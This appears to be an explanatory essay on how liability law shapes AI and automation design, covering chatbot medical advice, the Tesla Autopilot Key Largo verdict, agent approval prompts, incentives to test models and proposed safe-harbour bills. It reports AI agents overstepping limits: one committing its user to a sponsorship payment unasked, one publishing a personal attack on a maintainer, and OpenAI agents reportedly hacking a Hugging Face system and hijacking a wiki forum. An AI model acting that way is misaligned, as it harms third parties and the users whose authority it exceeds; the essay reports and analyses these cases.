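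A plaintiff would also have to show that the fuller answer is safer for patients. A doctor can catch a mistake in a schedule and watch for side effects, while a patient alone at home may not be able to. The structured review found something mildly harmful in two of the five answers that Opus gave the psychiatrist. Better answers also may not help much. In Bean and colleagues' randomised trial, which Gringras cites in IatroBench, people who used chatbots for medical advice did no better than people who didn't, although the models alone identified the right condition 94.9 percent of the time.

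Gringras's revised abstract for *Defensive AI* (2026) is more careful than his draft, offering the two arguments as alternatives that depend on whether a court treats the chatbot as a service or a product. A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI may test part of the theory. He alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. But he also says the advice was inaccurate, so a court could rule for him without deciding whether a developer is liable for what its model leaves out.

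### Do chatbots still hedge on ordinary health questions?

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no sign of chatbots avoiding low-risk health questions or burying the answers in disclaimers. Both should be more common if lawsuits were making chatbots defensive in general. The researchers worded 60 questions, on subjects such as vaccines and allergies, in different ways to produce 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. They then scored the answers of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Every model averaged between 1.000 and 1.002 for avoiding the question, and about the same for defensive disclaimers.

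OpenAI already faced at least a dozen suits by then. It had also moved away from flat refusals in 2025 by training GPT-5 to help as much as it safely could, for example by giving a partial answer. But the MIRA questions left out self-harm, psychosis and emergencies, the subjects of many of the lawsuits. A single test also can't show whether the models had become more or less cautious. Developers may have become more careful where they expect to be sued and more relaxed elsewhere, which would be a sensible response to liability.

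The models gave worse answers when the wording suggested that the user knew little about medicine. These answers left out more key information and offered fewer practical next steps, though two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230. Xu and colleagues reduced the problem for most of the models by instructing them to keep the medical content the same for everyone and change only the style.

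Lawsuits are unlikely to produce that improvement. Someone who gets a fluent, accurate but thin answer may never learn what the model left out, and a lawyer who read the transcript would find no refusal or mistake.

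## Does liability favour designs that leave a human in charge?

The models in Gringras's study gave doctors fuller answers than they gave patients. If one of those answers leads to harm, the patient could also sue the doctor. The same goes for anyone who supervises an automated system or approves its actions, because the developer can argue that this person caused the harm. Developers therefore have a legal reason to sell systems that assist people instead of replacing them, even where the people add little safety.

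In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in those conditions, stalled the plane.

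Suppose a supervised driving system has 100 serious crashes a year, each costing $1 million, and juries put a third of the fault on the company. An unsupervised system would have 50, but the company would bear all the fault. The supervised system would cost the company about $33 million a year in liability, and the unsupervised one $50 million. A company that considered only its liability would keep the supervised system, even though it has twice as many serious crashes.

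In principle, customers could correct this. Drivers or their insurers pay the other $67 million, so they should be willing to pay more for a car that spares them that cost. But few buyers know how likely they are to be held liable for a crash.

### What happened in Key Largo

The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving systems into levels. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within its permitted conditions.

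On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited itself to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't brake or sound an alarm, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). It ran into the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was badly hurt.

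Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had told the police that he looked down and ran the stop sign, and he agreed that watching for stop signs was his job. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that drivers without Autopilot also crash at that junction, and that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot.

Judge Beth Bloom still sent the case to a jury. Under Florida law, an injury can have several causes, and a defendant's part need not be the main one. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot made drivers complacent, which would make a mistake like McGee's foreseeable. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had shut off automatic steering 23 times because he wasn't paying attention. He could get it back by pulling over, shifting into park and then driving on. According to the manual, the steering feature was only for highways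 and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road.

The plaintiffs' alternative designs all kept the driver in the system. The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, as General Motors did with Super Cruise, and to monitor drivers better. One expert suggested disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced shut-offs. So the suit gave Tesla a reason to make sure drivers supervised the car, or to offer less automation, but not to build a car that needed no supervision.

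In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). It valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). In October the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist (Electrek). She upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

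McGee's presence therefore cut Tesla's compensatory damages by two thirds, but Tesla still faced a very large punitive award. It may matter that the victims were bystanders, because a jury can blame a driver, but not a pedestrian, for trusting Autopilot too much. These were the first third-party victims in such a case, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

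McGee's share of the fault could still reduce the punitive award on appeal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that share in arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, and the trial court based the cap on the full $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, says the cap should be based only on Tesla's share, which would make it $127.7 million. If the appeal court agrees, each percentage point of fault that a jury shifts from the company to the driver would reduce the most the company could owe in a case this size by $5.16 million ($1.29 million in compensation and $3.87 million in punitive damages). Makers would then have even more reason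 to keep a driver responsible.

The Chamber's brief also calls the verdict an "innovation tax". It points out that the plaintiffs claimed only that cars with Autopilot need road restrictions, driver cameras and better automatic braking, not that every car does. Tesla might have faced less risk of liability if it had offered no driver assistance. This is a fair point if Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes, but the brief doesn't show that it does. The brief has stronger support in a similar Autopilot case from 2025, in which a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages, partly because the car met industry standards.

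### Companies that offered to take the blame

In October 2015, Google, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo said within days of each other that they would accept responsibility for crashes their self-driving technology caused, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes?*. Harris replied in *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents* that every maker would be liable for such crashes anyway.

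Mercedes repeated the promise in March 2022 for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system (WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology*). An article in Carrier Management (2022) called the commitment "practically illusory" for American consumers. A company's promise to pay also can't settle who has committed a crime if a Level 3 car runs a red light and kills someone. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) says existing law leaves that question open.

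Mercedes's Drive Pilot went on sale in the United States in December 2023. It worked only in heavy daytime traffic, at up to 40 mph, on certain freeways in California and Nevada. Four months later, Fortune (2024) reported one sale in California. In January 2026 Mercedes dropped the system, which was the only one in America that let private drivers take their eyes off the road (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). BMW then dropped its own Level 3 system, which cost €5,110 in Germany and didn't work above 37 mph, in rain or near roadworks (BMWBLOG). Stellantis had shelved its version in 2025.

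Mercedes and BMW are now concentrating on more capable supervised systems, often called Level 2+. S&P Global (2026) attributes the shift partly to liability, which falls on the manufacturer at Level 3 and on the driver at Level 2, but it also cites expensive sensors, slow regulators and weak demand. Mercedes blames state-by-state rules and limited value to customers, according to WardsAuto, while BMW's head of research said there wasn't enough demand to make Level 3 profitable.

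These causes may be connected. S&P Global links the tight limits on speed, weather and roads to the manufacturers' liability, and those limits are why few people wanted to pay for the systems. The new Mercedes system handles city traffic, which is much harder than a motorway jam, but it lacks the backup steering, braking and power that Level 3 would require. Mercedes relies on the driver instead. That might be safe, but the change moves both risk and responsibility to the customer.

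Google's project became Waymo, which carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, so liability evidently doesn't rule out full automation. But the commercial benefit has to be large to outweigh the extra liability. Removing a taxi driver saves a wage, while a private owner who can look away in a traffic jam gains only a little free time. Mercedes still plans a faster Level 3 system and is testing a Level 4 taxi in Abu Dhabi.

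### Programming a car to be blameless

If there is no driver to blame, a company might try to build a car that is never at fault. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, proposed rules for such a car, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules turn ordinary ideas about careful driving into formulas. A car that follows them should never cause a crash, though other drivers may still hit it.

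The best-known formula gives the minimum distance a car must keep from the one in front:

*v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)² ÷ 2*b* − *v*ₓ² ÷ 2*B*.

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₓ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

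Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a response time of half a second, an *a* of 3 metres per second squared and a *B* of 8. The required gap is about 83 metres if *b* is 4 and about 42 metres if *b* is 6. Someone has to choose these values, and a company that follows the formula can be blameless at either distance.

A car that keeps its distance is usually both safer and easier to defend, but the design that is easier to defend can sometimes be less safe. For example, one design might be involved in ten crashes and cause none, while another is involved in four and causes one. A company worried about fault would choose the first, though its passengers would probably prefer the second. The Mobileye rules reduce this problem by requiring a car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another, even if someone else is at fault. How much they reduce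 it depends on which evasive manoeuvres the company counts as possible.

A jury may hold the maker of an automated car liable for a crash even when the car was not at fault. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments about crashes in which another driver was at fault. Participants held the maker of an automated car more liable than the maker or driver of an ordinary one, and more readily imagined ways the automated car could have avoided the crash.

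Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, points out in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that all automated cars running the same software have, in effect, the same driver. He proposes that courts judge that driver by how well it performed over many miles of testing before sale. A maker that had tested the system well enough, and told buyers about the remaining risk through the price of insurance, would not be liable just because the system made a bad decision in one crash, but it would still be liable if the system malfunctioned.

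This selects for safe driving more directly, as long as the tests count every crash, not just those the car caused. But collecting enough miles is difficult. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95 percent confident that its cars were no worse. A major software update could restart the count. Companies can learn faster from minor crashes and simulations, but then a court has to trust that those measures predict deaths.

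Geistfeld wrote about self-driving cars. Applying his approach to a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise, would mean testing the car and its driver together. The results would reflect drivers who look at their phones, so the maker could no longer assume that the driver is attentive.

### How people divide the blame

Surveys suggest that people blame the human more when both human and machine make mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. When only the person or only the machine had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might therefore put too little pressure on the makers of such cars. The split of blame in McGee's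 case fits this pattern, though the punitive award doesn't. Unlike jurors, survey participants don't hear weeks of evidence about what the company knew.

Doctors are in a similar position when software advises them. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories each. The software recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the software recommended standard care, participants blamed the doctor less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection, even though the doctor then followed custom. AI advice might therefore weaken the influence of custom in medicine, and it gives doctors some reason to agree with the software.

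In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues found stronger pressure to agree with the software. They asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the software had also missed the bleed, 50 percent sided with the patient. That rose to 73 percent when the software had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were about 64 and 79 percent. Compared with using no software, having software that made the same mistake did not clearly protect the radiologist.

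A radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to follow up every warning, including the false ones. Such defensive practice would undermine the purpose of having a radiologist check the software. Telling participants how often the software gave false alarms made them more forgiving, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. A hospital that keeps such figures could therefore make it legally safer for its doctors to disagree with the software.

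### When the user clicks "approve"

An AI agent can plan a task and carry it out in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Sebastian Heyneman asked one to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*).

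A California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using as a defence simply that the system acted autonomously. The law doesn't specify how to divide responsibility between a developer and a user, so a developer can still try to show that the user approved the action. The easiest way to do this is to design the system to ask the user for permission.

An agent that asked permission could have saved Heyneman a lot of trouble, but people who see hundreds of requests a day stop reading them. Suppose that an agent would take 100 dangerous actions. One design asks about everything, and users catch only 10 percent of the dangerous requests. Another asks only about serious steps, such as payments and deletions. It fails to ask about 10 of the 100 dangerous actions, but users catch 80 percent of the other 90. The table assumes that a developer pays for every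 harm its agent causes without asking, and for either a tenth or a third of the harms from actions a user approved.

| Design | Approved harms | Harms without asking | Developer pays for, at a tenth | Developer pays for, at a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about everything | 90 | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Asks about serious steps | 18 | 10 | 11.8 | 16 |

If approval is a strong defence, the first design is cheaper for the developer even though it allows more than three times as much harm. The second becomes cheaper once the developer has to pay for more than about 14 percent of the approved harms. These figures are invented, but they suggest that courts can improve the design while still taking the user's mistake into account. In this example, a share like the 33 percent assigned to Tesla would be enough to make the second design cheaper.

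Developers can also use their terms of service to make users responsible for what an agent does, but those terms can't bind people who never agreed to them. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had given it broad freedom and didn't review the post. The maintainer had no contract with either the operator or the developer, so he could try to sue both.

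There is a good case for holding that operator responsible, because he chose how much freedom to give the agent and could have read the post before it went out. Herbosch argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) that users who understand a tool's risks should be held responsible for using it recklessly. Otherwise, developers might withhold imperfect tools that are valuable to careful users. Users also control things that no developer can. Federal investigators found that a Tesla driver in Texas who hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). If drivers never had to pay for such crashes, some would probably take less care.

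Herbosch limits the argument to risks that users can understand. He thinks developers are generally in the best position to prevent harm, and that it makes little sense to shift responsibility to the user of something as complex as an automated car. Many agents are at least as hard to predict as such a car. Heyneman couldn't infer from a warning that an agent "may make mistakes" that it might buy a sponsorship.

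Yao suggests using the log of the interaction to find the point at which an agent left the task its user had authorised. In Heyneman's case, this would mean checking whether the agent ever presented the sponsorship to him as part of the plan. The method works well when an agent acted without asking for approval. If the agent did ask, the log records that the user clicked "approve", but not whether the request was clear or the user had time to read it. A developer could test this by planting harmless but obviously wrong requests among the real ones and counting how many users reject them. If almost nobody does, a court would have good reason to give the approvals little weight.

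## Do lawsuits discourage developers from looking for dangers?

A developer that planted wrong requests and found that users approved almost all of them would learn that its design was unsafe, but it would also create evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of a lawsuit generally gives developers a reason not to investigate the dangers of their own models, even under the negligence rules he favours.

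A safety test can help either side in court. The developer can present it as evidence of reasonable care. But if the test revealed a danger, the plaintiff can use it to show that the model could have caused the injury and that the developer knew of the risk, which can support a claim for punitive damages. A developer that worries about this can test less, write down less of what it finds, or tell fewer people.

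Ramakrishnan accepts that companies would have some reason to avoid bad news even if nobody could sue them, because it harms their reputation. But in other dangerous industries, a regulator can often demand tests and reports. He thinks AI developers face no comparable regulator, and this troubles him because most of the people who could discover the dangers of advanced models work for the companies that build them.

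Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. The developer could prevent 80 percent of the harm by testing for the flaw, but anyone still injured could use the test results in court. These invented figures leave out the cost of the test and the fix.

| Developer's choice | Jury's view | Harm | Chance of losing | Damages | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Nobody can tell if the model was to blame | $100 million | 10% | Losses only | $10 million |
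| No test | Failing to test was careless | $100 million | 30% | Losses only | $30 million |
| Test and partial fix | The developer knew and went ahead | $20 million | 60% | Twice the losses | $24 million |
| Test and partial fix | The developer took reasonable care | $20 million | 20% | Losses only | $4 million |

If juries are lenient toward developers who didn't know about a danger and harsh toward those who did, the test raises the developer's expected liability from $10 million to $24 million. The developer would have to prevent more than about 92 percent of the harm for testing to reduce its expected liability. In that case, developers have the strongest incentive not to look for dangers they can find but not fully fix, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations. If juries instead punish ignorance and reward testing, the test cuts expected liability from $30 million to $4 million.

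### Would strict liability help?

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability, which would make the developer pay whether or not it knew of the danger, would not solve the problem because evidence of knowledge would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both, but he thinks compensation for other losses is often too small to make companies careful.

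He adds that strict liability could make things worse, because a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove carelessness has to prove little more than causation. Each piece of evidence about what a model can do becomes more dangerous to the developer. For example, a developer can publish a model's weights or keep the model on its own computers, where it can log what users do. If a criminal uses the published version in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was involved. This gives the developer a legal reason to publish under both strict liability and negligence, but in a negligence case a jury could also decide that publishing the weights was careless.

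This argument is strong for harms that are hard to trace, but weaker when a transcript already shows what the model wrote. In that case, the developer gains little by avoiding evidence of causation, and strict liability would remove one of its reasons to hide what it knew.

### The chemicals that nobody tested

The same argument is much older in cases about toxic substances. Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80 percent of the chemicals on the market, and partly blamed liability law. Someone who develops cancer decades after using a chemical has to produce research showing that it can cause that kind of illness. The manufacturer is in the best position to do the research, but if it does none, the suit will probably fail.

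Careful testing, on the other hand, doesn't reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. Some states don't accept the state-of-the-art defence, and plaintiffs can often choose to sue there. Where the defence applies, a manufacturer loses it if a jury decides its testing fell slightly short, and the plaintiff can still use any bad results. The 80 percent figure doesn't show how much of the ignorance is due to lawsuits, though. Testing is expensive, and Wagner also blames weak regulation and a lack of demand from buyers.

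The law professor Margaret Berger reached a similar conclusion in a 1997 article, *Eliminating General Causation*. She proposed that a company that fails to take due care should be liable to the people it puts at risk, whether or not they later become ill. One of her examples was Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that many families blamed for birth defects. Its maker, Merrell, lost many jury trials despite strong scientific evidence that the drug was not responsible. In a passage quoted in *Scientific Gerrymandering and Bifurcation* (Edwards, Kuh and McDonald, 2020), Berger suggests that Merrell lost because it had failed to test the drug properly, even after it received reports of harm.

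Ignorance doesn't always protect a company. Merrell might have won more of the Bendectin cases if it had tested the drug earlier. But a jury may never hear that a manufacturer failed to test. Judges often divide these trials in two and have the jury decide first whether the substance can cause the illness. They usually exclude evidence about how the company handled its research from that first part, and if the plaintiff loses there, the trial ends. Edwards, Kuh and McDonald object that the jury needs this evidence to understand why so little research exists. They compare the problem to the destruction of evidence, which often allows a jury to assume that the missing material would have helped the plaintiff.

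Wagner limits her argument to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot also has many possible causes, but there is a transcript. Slow, widespread effects are more like those of a chemical. The states suing OpenAI also allege harm to users' critical thinking, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Establishing that would probably take large studies, and OpenAI has the best data for them.

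### When it is riskier not to look

Failing to test can itself be negligent. Wagner cites California decisions under which state-of-the-art testing included long-term animal studies for a medical device and following up on customers' complaints about tampons linked to toxic shock syndrome. By that standard, a developer would have to keep looking for dangers after releasing a model. Wagner also observed that when juries awarded damages despite weak evidence of causation, the manufacturer's testing had often been bad enough to justify punitive damages. Poor testing can therefore lead to the same punitive damages that Ramakrishnan expects developers to face if they know of a danger.

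Developers already rely on their testing in court. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said that before releasing GPT-4o it had done "thorough testing, including state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", that the model had passed, and that it had published a safety scorecard. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for weaknesses. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which is hard to do without tests.

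But this defence rewards tests that the model passes, so a developer could choose easy ones or stop testing once the results look good. For example, a test made up of short conversations could fail to reveal that a safeguard stops working after hundreds of messages. Such a test would still help the developer in court, unless the plaintiff's expert could explain to the jury what it missed.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that careful developers have more to gain than to lose from keeping good records. It cites a study of nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, whose work with judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. The paper contrasts this with Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance hid the "strategic overlooking"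 of uncomfortable facts. It calls for developers to record their decisions about risk and the reasons for them.

A record like that is also what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find. It could win the case for the developer if the reasons were good, or lead to punitive damages if they were bad. The nuclear evidence is also less reassuring because American law caps nuclear operators' liability for radiation accidents, so an operator has less to fear from a candid memo than an AI developer does. Insurance may be the better argument for keeping records, because a lower premium benefits the developer every year, whether or not anyone sues.

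Even if lawsuits discourage companies from looking for dangers, they give other people a reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan cites a study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds which found that private lawyers had directly helped investigate the defects behind some car recalls. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must find out what the company tested and what its staff discussed. So lawsuits could reduce a company's own research but still increase what the public knows.

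### What followed OpenAI's disclosures?

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a partial test of Ramakrishnan's argument. One of its agents had hacked a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026). In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

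On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and said it was introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). Such notices can expose a developer to lawsuits, because an organisation that finds an intruder in its systems may never discover whose agent it was unless the developer tells it.

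When eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, their complaints cited the company's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. This supports Ramakrishnan's claim that disclosures can become evidence. Ramakrishnan also argues that companies respond by disclosing less. Two days after the suits, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

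So the suits didn't immediately stop the disclosures. But OpenAI may have prepared the October reports before the states sued, and most of the 19 cases it had published by then dated from May or June. To find out whether the suits had any effect, researchers would need to know how many incidents OpenAI found before and after them, and how long it waited to disclose each one. The number of published cases wouldn't be enough to show this, because it could fall if the agents became safer, if OpenAI looked less hard for incidents, or if it disclosed fewer of those it found.

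OpenAI also had reasons to keep disclosing incidents. Reuters had shown that outsiders could discover an incident even if the company didn't disclose it, and hiding more incidents would strengthen the states' claim that OpenAI's assurances of safety were false. The risk of a deception claim therefore gives a developer a reason to disclose the dangers it knows about, although the risk of a design claim can still give it a reason not to look for them.

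### Could developers look for dangers without being punished?

One approach is to require developers to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But the definition covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so it leaves out most of the harms in the chatbot suits.

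California exempts these reports from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still demand the developer's own documents in discovery. A developer can report only what it knows, so unless the law also requires testing, a reporting duty gives it another reason not to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that injure someone after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Developers that didn't look could then have to pay more, but courts would have to decide how much searching was enough.

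Developers can also let outsiders look for dangers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

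These evaluators make it harder for a developer to remain ignorant, but their findings can be used against it in court. A plaintiff can quote a published report, and the developer can hardly deny knowing what was in it. If the report damages its defense, the developer may allow only a narrower evaluation next time. The evaluators also depend on the developer for access, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that injures someone should pay extra damages if it had not employed competent independent investigators. This would give developers a legal reason to keep such investigators, although they might look for the least demanding ones.

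The third approach is legal privilege, which lets a party withhold certain material from the other side in a lawsuit. Developers can already get some of this protection by having lawyers direct an investigation, because American law protects confidential legal advice and much of what lawyers prepare for expected litigation. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, or tests that a company would have run anyway. The rule that keeps safety fixes out of evidence doesn't fill this gap, because many federal courts don't apply it to the investigation that led to the fix.

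A legislature could create a broader privilege for safety research. Congress did something similar for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which protects analyses of medical errors that hospitals share with approved safety organisations. Patients can still get their medical records. An equivalent law for AI might protect a developer's analysis of why its model failed but let plaintiffs see the conversations and the version of the model involved.

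Such a privilege would encourage developers to investigate more candidly, but some injured people would lose their best evidence. It could also hide what a developer knew when it decided to release a model, which is often the main question in a claim for punitive damages. And if lawyers have to supervise the research to keep it privileged, they may stop some people from reading it, including the engineers who could fix the problem. A developer that keeps its tests secret generally can't use them in its defence. OpenAI, for example, would struggle to argue to a jury that its testing was thorough while refusing to let the Raine family see the results.

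## Would a safe harbour for AI developers improve safety or freeze it?

A safe harbour protects a developer from lawsuits as long as it meets conditions written into a statute, whereas a privilege keeps the developer's research away from the jury. With a safe harbour, developers could test their models with less fear of what they might find, and they would know in advance what the law expects. But if the standard is low, the protection removes the reason to exceed it, as in the earlier example of two companies facing one safety standard.

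American legislators have written several versions, which differ in what a developer must do and how much protection it gets in return.

| Bill or law | What the developer must show | Who sets the standard | When the standard changes | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | A published safety protocol and test report | Mostly the developer | When the developer changes it | No liability for the largest harms |
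| Federal RISE Act | Published documents about the model | Congress lists the contents, the developer writes them | Documents updated within 30 days of a new version or a serious failure | No liability for errors in professional use |
| California SB 813, as proposed in March 2025 | A certificate for the model | Private certifiers | State approval of a certifier lasts three years | No liability for injury or property damage |
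| California SB 813, as signed | An audit | A state agency identifies standards | "Regularly" | The jury may consider the audit |
| Texas and Colorado AI laws | That it found its own violation | Partly a federal standards institute | When the institute updates its framework | A defence against the state, not against injured people |

### Protection in exchange for documents

As introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* covers only "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would be liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, not if it was merely careless.

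To qualify, the developer must publish a safety protocol and, when it releases the model, a summary of its test results. The bill lists the subjects the protocol must cover, such as testing, cybersecurity and the thresholds for treating a risk as critical, but sets no minimum level of safety for the model. A developer could therefore qualify by meeting weak standards of its own. The developer also has to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so if it neglected its promised monitoring afterwards, it would keep its protection unless a court found the neglect reckless. A developer with a similar protocol can instead qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models, which at least involves an outside party.

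The size threshold also has the strange effect that a developer can owe less when more people die. Suppose a careless developer's model helps a terrorist make a chemical weapon, and a court values each death at $5 million. If 99 people die and nobody else is seriously hurt, the developer could owe $495 million, but if 100 people die, it owes nothing. There is a case for limiting liability for disasters, because no company can pay more than it owns and insurers may refuse to cover such losses. But a cap on damages would do this without removing the developer's liability entirely.

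OpenAI supported SB 3444, which critics called unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The state senate extended the bill's deadline three times and then returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, 2026). That month the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. It requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year. The audit duty would begin in 2028, and the bill gives individuals no right to sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

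The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, also offers protection in exchange for disclosure, but only when a licensed professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the system at work. The developer must publish a description of the model and a specification of how it should behave. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and must justify each redaction in writing. Particle News' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* reports that reckless or fraudulent developers would lose the protection.

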